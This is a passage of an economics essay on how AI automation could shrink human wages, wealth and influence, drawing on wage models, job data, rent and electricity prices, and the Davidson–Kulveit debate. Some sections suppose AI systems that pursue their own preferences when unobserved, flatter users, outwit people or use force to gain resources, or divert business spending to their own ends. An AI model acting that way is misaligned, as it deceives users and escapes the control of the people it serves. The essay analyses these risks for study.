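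Comparative advantage guarantees only that people who trade do at least as well as they would by making everything themselves, with whatever land and tools they have. They may still earn less than they did before the agent arrived, or too little to live on.

### Wages when machines can do every job

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the whole path to full automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do everything people can do. They divide human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to do each one. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute to output.

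Early automation raises wages in this model, as it does in Hanson's. Later, the whole workforce crowds into the few tasks that remain. Labour stops being scarce once the automated fraction of tasks reaches

K/(K + L)

where K is the supply of capital and L the supply of labour. Beyond that point, a worker earns only as much as the machinery that could do the same work.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are strong complements. It gives output and wages as multiples of their levels without automation.

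| Tasks automated | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise nearly sevenfold and then lose 85 percent of their value as automation goes from 83 to 91 percent of tasks. Output rises the whole time, so workers cannot tell from economic growth that their wages are about to fall.

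The example holds capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital delays the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. In one of their simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation but recover once investment catches up. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. Society could still reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and wages would keep growing if it reserved enough of them.

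In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a conclusion that sounds more reassuring. He assumes that machines can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In his model, some work, perhaps including producing energy and advancing science, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, so growth can continue without more of it.

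Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might suggest leaving some of it to people. If people alone did half of it, their output would stay fixed as the machines' half expanded, and growth would stall, so machines end up working in both halves. People can still work alongside them, but for no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, like the designer on $2 an hour. Supplementary work that stays human pays even less, or machines would take it over too.

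Labour's share of income can be no higher than

H/(Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work and Q is the computing power of the machines. If the machines have 99 times as much as it would take to replace everyone, labour gets at most 1 percent. The share can fall towards zero without anyone taking a pay cut.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce what they used to earn. In an efficient market, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already produce at least that much outside the zone. Since their wages equal what they produce, they must also earn at least that much. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that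 the AI economy wants, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, and in the table, wages also end up no lower than they were with no automation. Neither result guarantees wages as high as today's, which machines have already helped to raise. Restrepo's result also applies only to total wages. Where better software sets the pace of change, workers take a sudden pay cut when machines become able to do the last of their tasks.

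Machines might never replace people in some kinds of work. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes machines a lot of computation, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that people keep some essential physical work if replacing them would take more computing power than will ever exist. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all of today's computers and up to 10⁵⁴ in the long run. If those are even roughly right, people probably won't keep this work unless energy or materials run short long before computing power reaches that limit.

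### What has happened to jobs so far

Automation may not yet have reached the point where more of it lowers average wages. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), further automation would still raise the average wage, even though labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. It could also increase inequality and cut pay in some sectors.

AI's ability to do paid work is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Premise 1 is therefore not yet true even of remote freelance work, but it is much closer to being true than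 it was a year ago.

In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

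The most detailed evidence comes from US payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees each month until June 2026. They found no economy-wide job loss. Total employment at the sampled firms grew about 6 percent after November 2022, and about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace human tasks. Pay did not show the same pattern.

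Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) also found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing their jobs faster. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

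Some studies find that AI has had little or no effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking over the jobs themselves.

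These findings can all be true. A graduate who fails to become a programmer may take another job, which lowers employment among young programmers without raising unemployment among graduates. Slower hiring is also consistent with each firm deciding not to replace the juniors who leave. But the evidence so far points to a harder start for some young workers, far short of the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

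### Davidson's objection: the income still goes to people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and his co-authors, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a collapse in wages would not disempower humanity as a whole. If human wages collapse and AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own. Their AI systems can also invest it for them.

Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Companies can build more computers quickly, so any AI labour that earned more than its costs would soon face new competitors. The AI systems would then have nothing left to save. If their wages stayed above running costs, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

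Davidson also sees no reason competition would turn AI systems into owners. A person who wants to compete can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. This is a version of Christiano's idea that people can copy whatever strategy works for a rival.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) gives some support to the claim about AI wages. In its simulated freelance market, language models bid for work. When they could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another without communicating, and prices kept falling. But Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high, so competition among AI systems does not always drive down their earnings.

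Some AI systems might also earn more than their costs for a long time. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that competition doesn't stop every company from growing, because some have lasting advantages such as economies of scale. Davidson replied that AI wages would probably stay close to running costs, though not exactly at them. In Chiu and colleagues' market, agents could take several jobs at once, so those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share.

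The commenter's other point, which is harder to answer, is that an AI-run business could spend money on things its AI systems want and record the spending as a business expense. The AI systems would need neither wages nor property for this, and a tax on their income would miss the spending. Davidson agreed that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer.

### Why a few people might keep power

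Davidson does not expect ownership to protect everyone. He thinks economic forces point strongly towards a small number of people holding most of the wealth and power, and he accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he doubts that the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would lose power too. If alignment is solved, they will have truthful advisers to warn them, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement.

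He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each about ten times as likely as a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power.

Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that selfishness would be enough, even without an agreement. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote to keep it. They can let AI systems make nearly every decision, because Greenblatt's concern is who gets to spend the profits.

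His opponent in an online debate imagined two competing teams of humans and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The opponent predicted that the first team would win but its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI can seek power just as hard for the second team and let the team's members decide how to use what it gains. Its only extra task would be keeping them alive, which would take few resources, so each team would have close to an even chance.

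The answer changes if alignment is unsolved. In Greenblatt's example, one AI company starts anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. It spends a month on alignment work that has an even chance of succeeding. The delay lowers its chance of finishing first from a half to a third, and its chance of finishing first with an AI it controls is a sixth. Greenblatt assumes the delay happens only once. If every new generation of AI needs another such delay, careful companies will keep falling behind.

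### Why ownership may not last

Jan Kulveit begins his reply to Davidson with the difficulty of staying invested. He cites Beren Millidge's argument that it is hard to own a representative slice of an economy during a radical technological transition. A fund that buys every listed company will miss the winners if they stay private, and many of the companies it holds may fail. Another commenter noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

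Others answered that the same rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the difficulty moves wealth from most people to the few with access to the best investments. This supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated power better than the claim that everyone will lose power.

Kulveit also argues that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, since owners already depend on the state completely. A commenter replied that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people without wages may starve if they lose theirs. This seems right, and it means that an equally unreliable state becomes more dangerous as wages disappear.

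Kulveit also doubts that being nominally in charge gives people much influence. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings who had a real say over the rates and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say in either. Similarly, institutions could collect income in people's names without letting them decide how to use it.

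He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person at the top. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. If they are loyal to the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. Davidson asked why those officials would not notice and change the systems' goals.

One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. The objection weakens the comparison as evidence that owners could lose control without a fight, but Kulveit's other point, that a title can outlast the power that came with it, still holds.

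### Davidson's best case against his own view

Davidson also tries to give the strongest version of the opposing argument. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their AI systems do not try to seize power, but they pursue their own preferences when they can get away with it. To compete, people have to use these systems, which give them a little value while more than 99 percent of the systems' effort goes to other ends.

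People then justify this by coming to believe that the AI systems' projects are worthwhile or that the distant future doesn't matter, and they prefer AI advisers that agree. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. Governments can't agree to stop because each would have to let the other's AI inspect its systems, and neither trusts the other's AI.

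This version depends on misalignment. Davidson finds it coherent but doubts that culture would change that much. Part of his reason is that radical changes often happen as older generations die, and people in this future may live much longer. He also expects millions of capable AI systems to make progress on alignment in the meantime.

He then tries to make the argument without assuming misalignment. Companies that could build truthful AI might instead sell flattering AI, because customers prefer it, and eventually come to believe their own products. A few people would insist on the truth. They could keep their share of wealth by copying their rivals' methods, but that share might be less than 1 percent. If society voted on how to use distant resources, they would lose the vote.

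Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Company employees would also have strong reasons to want honest advice.

### If only most people lose

On Davidson's view, humans might keep nearly all the wealth. The original conclusion, that the human share of work, wealth and influence shrinks, would then hold for work but not for wealth. Premise 3 could still be true, because the gains would not reach most people. The argument would have to conclude that most people lose work, income and influence to a minority who own the machines, which would not require a coalition of AI systems either.

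One important advantage of this outcome over everyone losing power is that some humans could still share what they have, and doing so might cost them little. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would cost around 1 percent of today's world output, and the percentage would fall as output grew. His opponent answered that food is a low standard, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take something like all of today's output. That too could become a small fraction of a much larger economy, but most people would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government that could make the owners pay.

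Solving alignment would not remove this danger. Concentrated ownership might even help the owners prevent a complete loss of human control, because fewer people would have to agree. It could therefore help protect humanity from the worst outcome while leaving most people with less power.

Where the owners live also matters. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays about an eighth of its output to foreign owners of AI. Humans still own all the machines in this model, but foreigners gradually acquire about 70 percent of the country's capital, and a wealth tax on residents does not apply to them.

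Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Davidson proposes taxing AI to give everyone a sum of money, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision each year.

Such a scheme may be easier to start while most people still have some political and economic influence. Myerson suggests that democracy spread in the twentieth century partly because of the growth of a literate middle class, many of whom processed information in large organisations. AI could replace many of those workers and let fewer people run larger organisations. Most people would then have less power to demand a share of the income from the machines at the time they began to need it.

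## Rising rents on land and other fixed resources

An income from the machines protects people only if it buys what they need. Premise 4 is that humans depend on resources that the competitors also want or damage. If AI firms bid for the same land and electricity as everyone else, people who have to buy these things will pay more, while people who own them will get richer. Pollution is a separate problem because it hurts people without anyone outbidding them.

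### Scarcity rent

Scarcity rent is income from owning something whose supply cannot easily grow. Suppose a farmer rents a field beside a power line for $200 an acre each year, and a data centre company offers $20,000. The landowner can now charge the higher rent because nobody can make more land beside that line. If the company bid up the price of tractors instead, manufacturers would build more and the price would fall back.

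The supply of many resources, unlike that of land, can grow, but only slowly. Companies need years to build more power stations and chip factories, and the owners of the existing ones collect extra income in the meantime. The harm to buyers therefore depends on how fast supply grows as well as on how much AI firms will pay.

### An economy where machines are agents too

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats humans and machines alike, whereas economic models usually treat people as consumers and machines as tools. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, but the basic economic function is the same. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow until they run short of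 food. In the model, humans and machines multiply when they get more than they need to survive and die out when they get less.

In a simple version, output is

Y = T^(1/3) × (L_h + 3L_m)^(2/3)

where T is land, L_h is the number of humans and L_m is the number of machines. Each machine does the work of three people. Suppose there is one unit of land, and each human and each machine needs one unit of output to survive. The table shows where the economy settles. Numbers of humans and machines are in units, which could be millions.

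| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, without machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Humans, with machines | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Machines | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.22 | 3.00 |

In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and the landowners get the rest. Humans who own the land add machines until another machine would produce only enough for its own upkeep. At that point the machines use half the output, and the other half supports twice as many people as before. Each person gets a third of a unit in wages and two thirds in rent.

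If machines own the land, they multiply until they use everything they produce. A person could still find work in that economy, but would earn only about 22 percent of what they need to survive. This case has the same technology as the row above and differs only in ownership.

Who owns the land matters more as machines improve. If each machine did the work of thirty people, human-owned land would support about 138 units of humans. If machines owned the land instead, a person's wage would be about 2 percent of subsistence.

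The model is less realistic about people than about machines, since people in rich countries no longer have as many children as they can feed. If the human population had stayed at 1 instead of doubling when the machines arrived, each person would have received 1.67 units on average. The population could also decline without starvation, because families who can't afford a home with room for children may have fewer.

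*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), a later version of the model, also suggests how machines might come to own resources. They could start with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. They could also get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or using force. None of this requires an agreement among machines, because each could buy land for itself.

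### Three conditions that would spare humans

Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Humans own everything, so machines receive only their upkeep.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what humans consume.
- Human labour is essential for producing something that AIs cannot do without.

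Davidson's prediction that competition will push AI wages down to running costs depends on human ownership. Korinek notes that the machines could even be legally free, as long as they were "broke". The condition of human ownership would gradually fail if AI systems kept more of their earnings than they needed for upkeep.

People would be protected even if AI systems owned a great deal, as long as the two used different resources. For example, data centres in orbit could run on sunlight that would never have reached Earth, and would not need farmland. Separation is much harder to maintain on Earth, where solar farms can occupy farmland and a power station can supply the same electricity to a house or a data centre. Partial separation is still possible, and people lose less if AI firms want desert than if they want cities and good soil.

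The labour condition is met if even one human job is irreplaceable and AI systems depend on what it produces. Restrepo's estimates of future computing power make such a job look unlikely in the long run. If one did survive, it would mainly protect the people able to do it.

### Cheap goods can make land dearer

Even if no AI system ever bought anything, automation could still raise rents by leaving people with more money to spend on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens. People in the model want an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource. They can consume the basic resource directly or turn it into the automated good. If they share the same tastes for land and the basic resource, total rent is

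(β/γ) × (M − qX)

Here M is the total amount of the basic resource, and qX is total spending on automated goods (price times quantity). The weights β and γ measure how much people want land and the basic resource.

Suppose the two weights are equal, M is 100 and people spend 40 on automated goods, so rent is 60. If automation cuts the price of those goods by 90 percent and people buy five times as many, spending falls to 20 and rent rises to 80. If they instead buy fifteen times as many, spending rises to 60 and rent falls to 40. A lower price therefore raises rent only if total spending on automated goods falls.

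In Song's model, AI systems buy nothing and automated production uses no land. The model therefore leaves out the AI landowners in Korinek's model and the data centres that already compete for sites and power. Adding either would probably raise rents, so Song's result does not rule out higher rents when people spend more on automated goods. It does show that cheap AI services alone need not make land expensive.

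In this model, once people have bought their automated goods, the share of land each person can use is a weighted average of their share of the remaining purchasing power and their share of land ownership. With equal weights, someone who has average purchasing power but owns no land can use half as much land as the average person.

Dividing land equally would usually reduce this inequality, but Song finds that the division could increase it if the landowners had low incomes. Pensioners who own their homes but have little cash are a possible example.

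### Tenants, taxes and forced sales

Korinek's example also shows how machines could make people richer on average while hurting those without land. Suppose the human population stays at 1 and half of the people own all the land. Before the machines arrive, each owner gets 1.33 units and each landless person gets 0.67, which is already less than they need. Afterwards, each owner gets 3 and each landless person gets 0.33.

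A tax of a quarter of the land rent would bring everyone without land up to subsistence. The owners would still have 2.33 units each, far more than before. If machines did the work of thirty people instead of three, the tax could be less than half a percent of the rent. Economists have long liked taxes on land because owners cannot respond by producing less of it. A tax on the higher rents could therefore support people without land, but only if the state is able and willing to collect it.

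A tax on property values can force out owners who have valuable land but little income. Suppose a couple with a pension of $40,000 owns a home worth $300,000 and pays an annual tax of 1 percent of its value. If demand from AI firms raises the value to $3 million, the tax rises from $3,000 to $30,000. The couple can sell and become rich, but they will have to move somewhere the firms have not made expensive. Governments can prevent such forced sales by postponing the tax until the owner sells or dies, or by limiting increases in taxable property values, as California has done since 1978.

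A state can also take the land. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed a city to take homes for private development as long as it compensated the owners. Compensation protects the owners' wealth, but they still lose the land, and a less scrupulous government might not pay them. Owners would have less leverage to resist if the state no longer needed their taxes and work.

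Many people would sell voluntarily, because an AI firm could offer more than the land was worth to them. Korinek therefore suggests giving people restricted property rights, in what he calls a "human reservation". The Dawes Act of 1887 illustrates why the restrictions might matter. Under the act, the US government divided much tribal land into individual plots that the Native owners could not sell for 25 years. Once the government lifted the restrictions, often early, many owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

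Korinek's other proposals are to pay everyone a subsistence income and to steer technological progress. The income would have to rise with the price of food, housing and energy, because a fixed sum could stop covering rent even while electronics got cheaper.

### Electricity: where supply kept up and where it did not

Data centres offer an early test of how AI demand affects resource prices, although people still own them and mostly use them to serve human customers. They used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres modestly lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations, and extra customers spread these costs over more sales.

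A simple comparison between states could be misleading, because data centre companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues instead used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways to predict where data centres would go, since the fibre-optic cables that data centres need tend to follow those highways. They estimated that doubling data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 3.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent.

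The method assumes that the highway plan has no other effect on electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output. Comparing the same states over time gives an effect close to zero. Two of the researchers also work at EPRI, an electricity research institute with utility members. The evidence against a large price increase in those years still seems good. But Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and other equipment could reverse the effect, and their data stop in 2024.

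Supply has since fallen behind demand in PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM runs auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, report that the price of a megawatt of capacity rose from $28.92 a day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. In the next three auctions it was between $325 and $334, and only a temporary price cap kept it from going higher. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by about 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of these auctions.

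Such prices have attracted little new capacity. New or upgraded plants supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts sold in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the weak response to slow permits, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand and auction rules. Most of the $16.4 billion will therefore go to owners of existing plants, and much of this is scarcity rent. Constellation Energy alone sold capacity worth about $2.2 billion, mostly from nuclear plants. Without the cap, the price would have been about $555.

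*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres. Part of this cost is for data centres that companies have planned but not built, since the auctions buy capacity for forecast demand. Data centres account for a much smaller share of PJM's total wholesale costs, which also include the energy itself. These costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and data centres made up 9 percent of them, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026).

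In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. They estimate that errors in PJM's grid model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells energy data, including a rebuilt version of that model, so it has some commercial interest in the criticism. Both explanations can be true, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate rise in demand into a large rise in price.

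In Texas, the effect on households may depend heavily on where companies can build power stations. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced data centre projects with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Summer demand in the state already ranges from about 35 to 85 gigawatts. The projects would raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the high-demand season, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices, and the rest pays for power lines.

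If companies could build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents. These figures come from a model of one set of weather conditions. With gas plants only at existing sites, other years gave increases from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Developers may also cancel many of the projects, but even with a quarter of the planned demand, the wholesale part of the increase would fall only from 1.12 to 0.67 cents.

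### Memory chips, land and water

The price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, has risen much more steeply. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, global DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4 percent. That implies an average price about four and a half times as high. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that AI servers are driving the market while makers of consumer electronics struggle with the cost. Hively's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) describes how the shortage has also pushed up the price of graphics processors.

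Growth in DRAM prices slowed sharply in the last quarter of 2026, but supply has not caught up with demand. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments. Industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters, which would widen the gap between supply and demand in 2027. A handful of companies make nearly all the world's DRAM, so their market power may explain some of the price increase.

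Memory is unlikely to stay scarce the way land does, because companies can build more factories, and past booms have ended in gluts. In Song's model, even a fixed stock of computing equipment can lose its scarcity rent if better technology lets it do more work. The rent lasts only if demand keeps reaching the limit of what the equipment can do.

The clearest effects on land are local. Data centre companies want sites with good power and fibre connections, and in Loudoun County, Virginia, they have paid millions of dollars an acre. Few farmers or ordinary homebuyers could pay that much, although the sellers made a lot of money. Data centres still cover a tiny area compared with farms, so they can't explain national land prices, which also depend on interest rates, planning rules and population.

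Water prices are a poor guide to AI demand. Public utilities often set them to recover the cost of pipes and treatment instead of letting users bid for a limited supply. A data centre could therefore strain a town's wells long before water bills rose.

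## How competing firms push costs onto outsiders without colluding

If a data centre drains a town's wells, the households that lose their water have no part in the deal between the data centre and its customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it.

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that firms do too much harm to outsiders because they do not pay for it, and that a tax could correct this. Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people affected could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining with the firm.

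### A cheaper process that harms outsiders

Suppose ten firms make the same product at a cost of 100 per unit. A new process cuts the cost to 95 but does 20 of harm per unit to people who neither make nor buy the product. The full cost of a unit is then 115, so everyone taken together is worse off by 15.

Like the parcel firms, each of the ten switches without any agreement, regardless of what its rivals do. Competition then pushes the price towards 95, and a firm that refuses the process has to charge more than its rivals or lose 5 on every unit. Customers gain 5 per unit, outsiders lose 20, and the firms make no lasting gain.

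Merging the ten firms would not help the outsiders, because the merged firm would still save 5 per unit and pay nothing for the harm. Collusion can even increase the harm. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, which left more luggage space but meant more pollution.

A merger does help if the harm falls on the firms themselves. Suppose the process pollutes a lake that all ten firms use, and the 20 of harm from each unit is spread equally among them. A firm that adopts the process saves 5 per unit and bears only 2 of the harm, so it adopts. Once all ten adopt it, each saves 5 per unit but loses 20. A merged firm would bear all 20, so it would keep the old process. Three separate firms would also keep it, since each would bear nearly 7 of the harm it caused, which is more than the 5 it would save.

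A charge of 20 on each unit made with the harmful process would raise the unit's cost to 115, and all the firms would go back to the old process. In this example, any charge above 5 would be enough, so the government would not need to measure the harm exactly. But it would need to apply the charge to every competitor, which is harder if governments are competing to attract the firms.

Rivalry therefore keeps owners from acting on concern for outsiders, though it does not create the disregard for them. A monopolist who cares about the neighbours can give up 5 per unit and stay in business, but an owner with nine rivals cannot do so for long, and neither could a considerate AI agent running the firm. Critch's story of automated firms that use up resources people need to survive relies on the same kind of pressure.

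A monopolist without scruples may also do less harm than competing firms, because it produces less. James Buchanan made this point in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). Suppose customers buy 100 units at a price of 95, and one unit fewer each time the price rises by 1. Competing firms using the harmful process sell 100 units and cause 2,000 in harm. A monopolist using the same process makes the most profit by selling 50 units at 145, which causes 1,000 in harm.

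Buchanan's main concern was that a tax equal to the harm could make things worse when applied to a monopolist. If the harmful process were the only one available, the best output overall would be 80 units. The monopolist already makes fewer than that, and a tax of 20 would reduce its output further, to 40.

### Vehicle inspectors with rivals nearby

The best evidence that competition can worsen harm to outsiders comes from vehicle emissions tests. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so facilities could not compete by charging less. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year. A facility that lost a driver could also lose years of repair work.

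Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of an emissions testing facility raised its pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after accounting for differences in the cars and their locations. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, each rival led a facility to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars it should have failed, and the harm fell on everyone who breathed their exhaust.

Cars might pass more often in areas with many competing facilities for some innocent reason, so Bennett and his co-authors looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this also leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, which made the trick easier with older cars. Nearby rivals raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect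 on the newer ones. Rivals also had no such effect at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose.

New facilities responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, perhaps because they had few loyal customers and could not attract more with low prices. This fits the worry that newcomers may start a race to the bottom. But each extra rival adds little to the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors wrongly passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Much of the cheating would probably continue with fewer rivals. The effect of competition may also be weaker in markets where firms can compete on price.

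### Industries that do more damage than they add

Harm to outsiders can be very large even where competition is weak. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated the damage from each US industry's air pollution in 2002. They used a computer model to add one ton of a pollutant at each of 10,000 sources and calculate the extra illness, early deaths, crop losses and other damage across the country. They then multiplied the damage per ton by each source's actual emissions.

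The damage totaled $184 billion. In seven industries, it clearly exceeded value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. Coal-fired power stations did $53 billion of damage, or 2.2 times their value added. The ratio was 4.7 for sewage treatment and 6.7 for waste incineration. These estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to early deaths and on how deadly fine particles are assumed to be. Under different assumptions, the ratio for coal power ranged from 0.8 to 5.6.

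These figures do not mean the country would be better off without the industries. Sewage plants, for example, are worth far more to the public than the fees they collect. But coal plants could have polluted less at a reasonable cost. They needed permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and for most plants another ton did more damage than a permit cost.

Muller and colleagues did not test the effect of competition. Most American sewage plants belong to local governments, and many power companies in 2002 were regulated monopolies, so the damage they caused supports the view that firms can disregard outsiders even when they have no rivals. It also gives a sense of how much harm could follow if AI firms need much more electricity and the cheapest supply is dirty.

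### A laboratory market with a harmless alternative

Experiments suggest that people can keep their scruples under some competition. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) created a market where participants could make money by harming someone outside it. An earlier paper of the same title (Bartling and Weber, 2013) describes the Swiss part of the experiment in detail.

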